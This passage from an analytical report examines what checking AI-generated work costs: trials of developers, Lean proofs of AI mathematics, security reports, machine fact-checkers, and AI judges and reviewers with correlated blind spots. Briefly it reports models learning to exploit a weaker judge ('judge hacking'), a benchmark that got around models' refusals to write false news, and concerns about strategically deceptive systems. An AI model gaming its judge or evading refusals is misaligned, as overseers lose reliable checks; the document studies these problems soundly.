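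That reply seems right for ordinary work, where a buyer can accept some flaws and still benefit. Wentworth answers that if a dangerous system's safety depends on even one property that people can't check, such as whether it is strategically deceiving them, checking all its other properties doesn't make it safe to delegate to. His evidence about everyday goods is mostly anecdote, and he accepts that testing his claim properly would mean researching a great many objects in depth.

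Wei and Wentworth may both be right, but about different kinds of work. If AI masters the easily checked tasks first, automatic checks can handle much of that output. The work that still needs a person's judgment will then mostly be the kind Wentworth describes.

### When a machine's work is worth having

Whether checking is cheaper than producing matters less to a manager than the total. Using the machine pays when

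G + C + r × R + E < H

where G is the cost of generating the work, C the cost of checking it, r the chance that the reviewer rejects it, R the cost of redoing it, E the expected loss from errors that pass, and H the cost of doing the work oneself. H should include the loss from one's own mistakes.

For example, suppose a task takes a person one hour and costs $100. The machine does it for $2, and a 20-minute check costs $33. The reviewer rejects 15% of the results and redoes them by hand, which adds an average of $15 per task. One result in 100 contains an error that passes the check and does $1,000 of damage, which adds another $10. The total is $60, so the machine is worth using. If the check took a full hour, the total would be $127, and it would still exceed $100 if generation were free, at $125.

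### When a check is worth making

A separate rule tells the manager whether to check at all. A check pays when

error rate × detection probability × loss > cost of the check

If 2% of items contain an error, a check finds half of the errors, and each missed error costs $1,000, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10 per item. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, the check costs more than it saves when it takes longer than six minutes.

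A check breaks even at six minutes, but the most profitable check may be shorter. In the earlier model, where the chance of noticing an error is the same every minute, suppose a six-minute check finds half of the errors. The most profitable check then lasts just under three minutes and finds about 28% of them. A modest improvement in the machine can bring the error rate below about 1.4%, at which point even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves and it is best not to check at all.

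The table keeps the detection rate at one half and the loss at $1,000. In each row the machine makes a tenth as many errors per item as in the row above, and people use it for 100 times as much work.

| Error rate | Longest check that pays | Items a month | Errors missed with checks | Errors missed without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 minutes | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.2% | 36 seconds | 100,000 | 100 | 200 |
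| 0.02% | 3.6 seconds | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Short checks are less effective than they appear in the table. A person can read about 14 words in 3.6 seconds and will rarely find half the errors in that time. In practice, a manager who follows the rule would probably stop human checks altogether by the last row, and the monthly loss would be $2 million.

That may still be a sensible decision. The loss per item has fallen from $10 with checks to 20 cents without them, and if each item is worth more than 20 cents, the manager gains by producing more. The growing total loss is a sign of a mistake only if the rule contains the wrong numbers.

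The average loss from an error is easy to get wrong. Suppose that most errors cost $1,000 but one in 10,000 costs $50 million. The rare disaster adds $5,000 to the average, which raises the justified checking time from six minutes to 36. A manager who had seen only a few hundred errors would probably never have seen such a disaster, and would set the checking time without accounting for it.

The firm may also bear only part of the loss. If it pays only $100 of each $1,000, the longest check worth its cost to the firm falls from six minutes to 36 seconds. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this problem. They divide work by whether it is cheap to automate and whether people can afford to verify it, and they call work that is cheap to automate but unaffordable to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms there have a private reason to use unverified work, because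 they keep the gains while others bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also assume that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation, while human time limits how far the cost of verification can fall. Better tools for reviewers would weaken the assumption about verification.

Both rules treat errors as separate events, but missed errors can accumulate when a machine builds on its own accepted work. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models an AI system that generates candidate discoveries, keeps those that pass a check and retrains on them. Suppose half of the candidates are invalid and the check wrongly accepts 1% of those. In a batch of 10,000 candidates, 50 errors get through. That matters little early on, when a batch may contain 2,000 new, valid discoveries. Once the easy discoveries are used up, a batch may contain only 20, and the system then adds more errors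 than new discoveries, even though the check is as accurate as before.

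## What checking AI work has cost in practice

To use the break-even rule, a manager needs to know what a check costs, but few fields have measured it. The useful figure is the hours or dollars spent on checking per unit of machine output. It also matters whether a person or a machine did the checking, and who paid for it.

### Developers' time

The most careful measurement of human checking comes from software development, though it is already old. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Random assignment decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was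 allowed. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and labelled what the developers were doing. When developers had AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. This accounts for only part of the slowdown. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup. Even if that work took no time, the task would still take 108 minutes.

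But 9% probably understates the time lost to unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and when they rejected one they often wrote a new prompt and tried again. One said he had wasted at least an hour this way before doing the task himself. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and every developer said they had to modify it. These developers knew their projects so well that they could do the work by hand unusually quickly, which makes it harder for any AI tool to save them time.

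METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because some developers refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. METR therefore calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the speedup. It also found that developers who run several agents at once struggle to say how long they spent on any one task, which will make checking time harder to measure too.

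In May 2026, respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI made them three times as fast, at the median, and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

All of these figures concern total working time. Surveys that ask about review suggest it has not sped up as other tasks have. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of developers reported spending less time writing code, and reviewing was the only one of six tasks for which the average answer showed no saving. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents, and about half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Reading through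 the changes themselves was still their most common way of checking, at 56%, while 38% relied on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool.

Some AI work goes unchecked. SRLabs cites a Sonar survey in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. If a team spends little on review, that can therefore mean either that checking was easy or that people skipped it.

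Employers usually know how much they spend on AI. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) matched five weeks of token use by 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains with their commits, the changes they saved to the company's code. When an engineer used twice as many tokens in a week, they made about 10% more commits. JetBrains metered every token its coding agents used, but the researchers had no data on what they consider the larger cost, the engineers' own time.

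A machine can do some of the checking, and the cost depends on how often it checks. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 500 software problems. In one arrangement, the agent proposed three actions at every step and a model picked the best, which raised the total cost to two to four times that of an unchecked agent. When MiniMax-M2.7 judged its own actions this way, the cost more than tripled and it solved 75.3% of the problems, compared with 75.5% without checking.

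A small model trained for the job did better by requesting alternatives only at the 3.4% of steps where an action looked doubtful. The agent then solved 77.2% of the problems and cost 9% more to run. That is about nine more problems out of 500 for the cost of 45 extra runs, or five per additional solution. The improvement is not much larger than the spread between repeated trials, and Zou and colleagues count the small model's running cost as zero.

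### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians have a much stronger machine check. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to follow. A small program called the kernel checks whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from those axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. This is true whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however long it is.

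A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Suppose a theorem says that every fluid flow of a certain kind stays smooth, but the definition of that kind contains two conditions that no flow can meet at once. Then the theorem is trivially true because no such flows exist, and Lean will correctly accept a very short proof. Lean's conventions can also mislead a reader. It sets 1 ÷ 0 equal to 0, and does the same for 3 − 5 when working with whole numbers that can't be negative. A reader also has to check the axioms, since a file may assume something it was supposed to prove, and to judge whether the result is interesting, which Lean can't do.

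Checking that a result was translated correctly into Lean takes much less reading than checking a full proof. In August 2026 OpenAI released proofs of ten results by an unreleased model. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, notes that the release lists twelve main formal statements and the axioms behind each, so a reader can check the translation by reading those instead of 249 pages. The reader also needs to understand the definitions that the statements use, which may take longer than reading the statements.

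thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. That leaves out the work of people. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and they take responsibility for their correctness.

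OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) acknowledges that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to noze, when one of the company's models solved a geometry problem in May that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion to it.

That approach would be hard to repeat for OpenAI's next release. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Many, but not all, of the proofs came with Lean versions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction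 Watch, reports that a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also corrected proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations in 14 others. OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the share with faults could be higher because outside mathematicians had barely begun to read the manuscripts.

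No one knows how long a full check would take. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that major results typically need months or years of expert review. If each of the 372 groups took one specialist a month, checking them all would take 31 years of work. Academics whom OpenAI does not employ would do most of it, though the company has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to release the papers, but the panel has not endorsed the findings.

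AI work may also be harder to read than usual. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The colleague said that as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof could show that such a result is correct, but other mathematicians would still have trouble building on it.

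One result allows a direct comparison of solving time with machine-checking time. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Checking, including translating the proof into Lean, therefore took about a fifth as long as solving. Both figures are OpenAI's own, and they leave out the time mathematicians will need to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

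### Security reports

AI also finds security flaws in software. A report of a flaw protects nobody until someone confirms the flaw, fixes it and releases the fix, and users install it. SRLabs describes a case in which most of these steps were still uncertain. In early 2026 Anthropic reported more than 500 high-severity flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. Anthropic took on at least the first check, using people to validate the flaws and help with fixes.

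On 20 February Joe Malcolm wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list, about the three flaws Anthropic had presented as examples. None appeared to have a CVE, the standard public identifier for a known flaw, and two of the fixes did not appear to be in any release yet. Malcolm wondered whether the software's maintainers disagreed about how serious the flaws were, and whether the other findings had fared the same way.

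Three examples can't show how many of the 500 flaws went unfixed, and SRLabs gives no rate. To work out the rate, and how far fixing lags behind discovery, someone would have to follow a whole batch of reports and record when maintainers confirmed each flaw, fixed it and released the fix. If a maintainer took two hours to confirm or dismiss each report, 500 reports would take 1,000 hours, about half a working year, before anybody wrote a fix.

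Reports can also create work that does little for security. In reply to Malcolm, Eli Schwartz pointed to a proposed change to OpenSC, a widely used smart-card library. The change replaced a standard function that tends to trigger automated warnings. Schwartz thought it was meant to reduce the number of reports, and that the maintainers did not necessarily believe it made the software safer.

SRLabs recommends not starting work on a finding until it comes with evidence: a way to reproduce the problem, a failing test, or an argument showing how an attacker could reach the flaw. This moves part of the work back to whoever sends the report. Running a demonstration is usually much quicker than deciding whether a well-written description is true, although a maintainer still has to judge how much damage the flaw could do. SRLabs also uses AI late in its own audits, after its people understand the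 system, because otherwise they would spend their time sorting the tool's output. It says validation still takes the most effort. SRLabs sells audits, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Malcolm's questions don't depend on it.

### Machine checkers priced in cents

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the price of writing a false article with the price of fact-checking it. They asked seven language models to write false or misleading news articles on 60 topics, using several methods to get around the models' refusals. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the articles by searching the web.

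| Model that wrote the article | Cents to write | Cents to check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 14 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Average of all articles | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12 |

The ratio of checking cost to writing cost exceeds 100 only for the two cheapest models. Most of the difference between models comes from the cost of writing, which varies 33-fold, while the cost of checking stays between 15 and 22 cents. If writing became ten times cheaper, the ratio would rise tenfold even though no article would be harder to check. A newsroom would still pay about 18 cents to check each article, but it would probably have many more articles to check.

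Web searches made up about two-thirds of the cost of checking. The agent made four or five searches per article, at an assumed price of 2.5 cents each, so cheaper searches would reduce the bill considerably. The rest of the cost is an estimate based on the length of the agent's transcripts. Human checking would almost certainly cost far more, since a fact-checker paid $30 an hour earns 20 cents in 24 seconds. Spending 18 cents on an article did not always produce a verdict, because the agent could not settle claims that required an expert or unpublished data.

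Checking also cost more than writing in an experiment on medical notes. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) had AI write notes from 250 synthetic doctor-patient conversations. Using GPT-4.1 for every note cost $2.50, or one cent each. Four automated evaluators, which accounted for most of the total spending, checked for invented facts, omissions and inconsistencies, and sent faulty drafts back for revision.

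These checks made a much cheaper model usable. A small model running on one consumer computer got 27% of its notes past the evaluators on the first attempt and 75% within three rounds. When GPT-4.1 wrote only the notes that the small model had failed on, the cost of generation fell to $0.73. Most of the money went on checking, so the total cost fell by a much smaller percentage.

But the evaluators applied the researchers' own rules, which don't measure medical correctness. Only 32% of the reference notes supplied with the conversations would have passed, mostly because the rules on completeness were strict. A hospital would also need doctors to check how many harmful errors the evaluators missed.

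### Papers that every reader has to check again

Research papers have no easy, general check of this kind. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, a position paper from May, Ma (2026) explains why they take so much work to check. A reviewer judges whether a paper is new, whether it matters and whether its claims are valid. An expert can often form a first opinion on novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure. To judge validity, the reviewer must find the main claims, locate the evidence for each and identify unstated assumptions. They must then decide whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the methods were suitable, while keeping track of limitations.

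Ma blames much of this work on prose. An author may know exactly which result supports which claim, but an article scatters that information, and a limitation may be in a different section from the claim it weakens. Each reader then has to piece the argument together, and if an AI system wrote the paper, there may never have been a coherent argument.

Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links its claims to the evidence, assumptions and definitions they depend on. Readers could then check one link at a time. Suppose a blueprint takes ten hours to make and saves each careful reader half an hour. It would need 20 such readers to save as much time as it took, and many papers probably never get that many. Journals might have to require blueprints, since the author does the work and others save the time. Even a clear blueprint can't show that the data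 are genuine, and someone who uses AI to produce plausible papers could produce plausible blueprints too.

Some institutions have moved the checking elsewhere. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began accepting survey articles only after they had passed peer review. This spares its moderators some work and leaves the reviewing to journals and conferences. Ma ranks the parts of a scientific check by effort but does not estimate the hours or dollars they take.

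### Comparing the fields

Checking is cheapest when people and machines have something definite to run or compare, such as a test, a formal proof or the transcript of a conversation. Quick feedback from real use can replace some of this checking. The first users of a program that crashes will soon report the bug, whereas a false claim in a research paper may go unnoticed for years. But this feedback arrives after somebody has used the work, so it saves money only where early mistakes do little harm.

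| Field | Checker and who paid | Cost of checking | What lowers it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Developers; they or their employers paid | About 11 minutes in a two-hour task | Executable tests, quick feedback from users | One trial with early-2025 tools |
| Software | A model choosing between actions; the agent's user paid | 9% extra for doubtful steps, 100% to 300% extra for all steps | Checking only doubtful steps | One benchmark, with the small checker counted as free |
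| Mathematics | Lean; OpenAI paid | 17 hours after 88 hours of solving | Formal proofs with short statements | One result, from OpenAI |
| Mathematics | Outside mathematicians, mostly at their own or their universities' expense | Unknown | Lean proofs, readable explanations | No measured hours |
| Security | The finder first, then the maintainers | Unknown | A demonstration that anyone can run | A few public cases |
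| News articles | An AI agent; newsrooms and platforms would pay | 15 to 22 cents an article | Public sources, cheaper searches | Estimated prices, no human checkers |
| Medical notes | AI evaluators; the provider would pay | More than the one cent it took to write a note | A transcript to compare with the note | Synthetic conversations |
| Research papers | Reviewers and readers, each paying again | Unknown | Explicit links between claims and evidence | An argument and a prototype |

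We have the least evidence about checking done by people, because maintainers and peer reviewers rarely record their hours, whereas researchers can add up what machine checking costs. Most of these figures also leave out the errors that the checks missed, so a low figure in the table may mean only that the check was shallow.

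## What is gained when machines review machines

A machine check can take seconds and cost cents, so a team that is short of reviewers may use one model to check another's work. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model writes an answer and a second model, the judge, reviews it. The judge gets the user's request and the answer, sometimes with a list of criteria or a reference answer. It then criticises the answer or decides whether it is good enough. Depending on the design, a person then sees the judge's comments, only the cases it did not settle, or nothing.

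A model that reviews another model's work can only catch errors it has the information to recognize. It may see the user's request but not the company policy that the other model had to follow. If the policy forbids refunds after 30 days, a reviewer that hasn't seen it will probably approve a polite, clear reply that promises a refund after 60.

A machine reviewer can have three roles, which go wrong in different ways. As an aid, it gives comments or evidence to a person who still decides every case but may adopt its mistakes. As a filter, it settles the cases it is sure about and sends the rest to a person, so nobody sees its confident mistakes. As a replacement, it decides everything, and people discover its mistakes only when they cause trouble. An aid can become a replacement without anyone deciding that it should, as may have happened with many requests at the software company where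 AI reviews spread while human review declined.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. But some errors are hard for everyone, so misses tend to coincide. If each reviewer misses a share m, and φ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

With φ at 0.5 this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, three times as many as with independent reviewers.

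| Correlation | Errors both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.41 | 10.6% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The values 0.41 and 0.6 come from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, who compared wrong answers on the same questions. The correlation was 0.60 between a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model, and 0.41 between people and a model. If a person and a second model miss equally many errors, the person is therefore the better second reviewer. (People and models in that experiment got over a third of the questions wrong, so the table only illustrates what such correlations do.)

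Adding more models may hardly help. For example, two models' misses have a correlation of 0.5 if every model misses the same 11.1% of errors and each independently misses a tenth of the rest. A third model then lowers the share of errors that all of them miss from 12% to 11.2%, and further models can't lower it below 11.1%. If three models each missed 20% of errors independently, all three would miss only 0.8%.

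Models seem to share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models also made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy. Using a different kind of machine may not solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of judge, and combining the two helped little. Human raters in that study sometimes disagreed about the right answer, so some of the shared "errors" may be matters of opinion.

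### Help that people follow too closely

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) traces machine criticism back to 2022, when Saunders and colleagues showed that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT did the same for code. Such critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

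Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested which kind of AI help makes people better at judging whether sentences written by Gemini are accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, and different groups of raters recruited online saw different parts of this work. The researchers focused on 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. Without help, raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. With only the search results and quotations, they were right on 79.3% and 64.0%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised the first figure to 86%, but made raters significantly worse on the sentences that the AI had got wrong.

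Once the pool of raters had more practice, the quotations, which had been the better kind of help, no longer improved their accuracy. The full output, with verdict and confidence, made it worse.

Shi and colleagues found the same problem in a wider set of tasks, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Working without help, committees of three raters correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet had got wrong. When Sonnet offered them up to three possible answers with reasons, they got only 20.6% of those questions right. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they did better where Sonnet was right. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the drop in corrected errors. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational, so it doesn't prove that the help caused the decline.

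Giving people part of the task instead of a proposed answer may reduce over-reliance on the model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found less sign of it when people answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers. Shi and colleagues tried a similar method, but the model had usually filled in the answers already. People corrected 21.8% of its errors with this method, compared with 36.2% without help.

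### Critics and debates

Debate also gives the reviewer more than a single verdict, because two models argue for opposite answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, as part of a set of experiments with 507 people. Non-experts chose between two claims about a little-known scientific or technological development. By design, about half began with a false belief about it. After they read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which was sometimes false, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

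People evidently learned something from hearing both sides, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3%. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, a one-turn debate did not help raters.

Debate helped model judges less than it helped people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Panels of seven models did no better than panels of three, as expected if the models share blind spots. But the models were far more accurate than the people because they knew more to begin with. Models were also more accurate in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an experiment on claims about COVID-19, where model judges given human-like profiles reached 78.5% and people 70.1%. So someone who wants the most accurate verdict on such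 questions might reasonably choose a model.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a model judge, using programming and logic problems with known answers. A critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With a critic, these judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single independent critique probably gives most of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a buyer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

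### An AI review for every paper

The largest trial of a machine reviewer as an aid to peer review took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost less than $1 a paper. Every paper also got at least two human reviews, and the AI gave no scores.

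In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members asked to compare the AI reviews with human ones, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would likely have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. They may have been careful not to defer to it, or it may have added little to the decision.

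Respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained somewhat more errors of their own. These are opinions from people who chose to answer, and they can't show how many criticisms were right. The pilot also didn't reduce the human workload. No AI review replaced a human one, and some respondents complained that the length of the AI reviews created extra work.

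### Errors that a filter never passes on

Filters save human time. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They accepted the verdict when confidence was above 62% and sent the other sentences to people.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Sentences people rated |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 1,918 |
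| AI alone | 87.7% | 0 |
| AI, with unsure cases sent to people | 89.3% | 280 |
| The same, with people seeing search results and quotations | 91.3% | 280 |

The filter gave better results than either people or the AI alone, and people rated only 15% of the sentences. But even the best arrangement left about 167 errors, about 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences that no person rated. More careful human reviewers can't reduce the 125, because they never see those sentences. Sending people more sentences wouldn't have helped either, since the researchers had already chosen a cutoff that gave close to the best overall accuracy. They chose it using the same sentences, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should.

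Shi and colleagues did not find the same gain across a wider set of tasks. A perfect filter, which always picked the right answer when either the people or Sonnet had it, would have reached 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Real filters had to choose based on the confidence of the model and the raters. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, the best rule for each one averaged 0.3 points below the model or the raters, whichever was better. A filter can use the different strengths of people and models only if it can identify which one is likely to be wrong.

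### Forty-five scientists compare the reviewers

Finding out what authors would lose if AI replaced their reviewers requires comparing individual criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human criticisms came from the journals' published reviews. The AI criticisms came from agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could make up to five criticisms per paper.

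Scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those by the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 was wrong more often, but its correct criticisms were more often important.

The AI reviewers also repeated one another. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism with those of another reviewer of the same paper. The criticisms matched in 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3.4% from two people, and 5.1% from a person and an AI. The three models come from different companies, so using several suppliers doesn't guarantee different opinions. The limit of five criticisms may explain part of the gap, because it pushes each model towards the most prominent faults. The matching was also done by a model, which agreed with human labels on 93% of 164 test pairs, and the researchers corrected for its error rate.

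A panel of AI reviewers therefore adds less than its size suggests. One AI reviewer raised 36.3% of the human criticisms that scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported. Three independent reviewers with that rate would have raised 74% of them, but the three models together raised 59.2%. Authors who got three AI reviews instead of their human ones would lose about four in ten of these criticisms. They would also gain some new ones, since about a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and 82% of those were correct. A new human panel would also miss many of these criticisms, because one person typically raised only about a quarter of another's.

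Some of the AI reviewers' faults are unlikely to cancel out across a panel. The scientists most often complained that the models did not know what was normal in a field. One agent faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing details that research teams at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep internal. The scientists also often complained that an agent had said something was missing when the paper contained it.

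### Who checks the checker?

If a model replaces a reviewer, somebody still has to decide whether to trust the model. A second model could check the first, but then the second needs checking too. The chain must end either with a person, who is as slow as before, or with a machine that nobody has checked.

Catalini and colleagues warn that machine checking can also create false confidence. In their economic model, a machine checker makes verification cheaper, so firms count more of their work as verified. If the checker fails in the same ways as the machine that did the work, many errors remain despite a high official share of verified work. A firm whose staff can check only a fifth of its output could have a model check the rest, report that it checks everything, and have less reason to look for errors.

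Catalini and colleagues assume that checker and producer share failures but don't measure how often. The correlations reported by Shi and colleagues suggest that they do share them. Even at a correlation of 0.6, however, a second model catches about a third of what the first one missed, as the earlier table shows. The false confidence comes from treating the second check as independent, which would put that share at 80%.

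People can learn how good a checker is without checking all of its decisions, which is a practical answer to the regress. They can plant known errors and count how many the checker finds. Anthropic's classifier got its score of 89% on dangerous commands this way. The test takes the same human effort whether the checker then handles a thousand items or a billion. Biswas and colleagues tested their reviewer on 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. It found 63.9% of them, while a model given one simple request to review the paper found 42.9%. Their reviewer did better on errors of correctness (76%) than on errors about a paper's significance (45%).

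Like the classifier's score, these figures leave out false alarms. They also depend on where the errors came from. One model wrote them and another decided whether each review had caught them, so the test probably left out errors that no model recognises.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the errors that reach the checker. Many AI producers already check their own work, which removes the easy mistakes. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a checker that finds 80% of ordinary errors finds only 40% of those that another model has let through. A better test would use the producer's real mistakes that people discovered later. People can also inspect a random sample of approved work, which may reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

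A good score can also go out of date. If developers train a model to satisfy a particular judge, it may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which Carro and colleagues call "judge hacking". They cite an experiment in which AI debaters learned to do this when trained with a weaker model as judge. Developers would therefore need to repeat the test with new errors after each round of training.

### Ignoring the writing

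In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes changing what human reviewers read. A polished paper used to be a sign of months of work, but AI can now produce polished prose for almost nothing, so reviewers can no longer infer much about the research from the quality of the writing. Kostakos expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers, and wants people to decide which work is worth pursuing.

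Each submission would have a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. People would read the brief and judge whether the work is worthwhile, the approach convincing and the likely gains worth the effort. Models would check the appendix by recalculating the statistics, rerunning the code and re-examining the data. The human reviewer would receive the models' checklist with the brief, and a paper would have to pass both checks. At 238 words a minute, the brief would take about six minutes to read, compared with 37 minutes for a manuscript of 8,820 words, the average length in the study by Kim and colleagues.

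Some evidence supports dividing the work this way. In the AAAI pilot, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was their poor assessment of novelty and importance. The scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues praised AI reviewers for inspecting code, which one scientist said he doesn't regularly have time to do. But people also judge papers inconsistently. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, another AI conference, where a second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. Those committees were judging more than whether the work was worthwhile, but there is little reason to expect much closer agreement on that question alone.

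An obvious objection is that short briefs would reward salesmanship. Kostakos replies that a seductive brief fails if a sound appendix doesn't support its claims. That reply relies on the machine check, which can confirm that the results follow from the data, but not necessarily that anyone collected the data. Kostakos calls the proposal a provocation and leaves open who would audit the models that verify the appendices. A journal could begin such an audit by planting errors in the appendices of papers it has already accepted.

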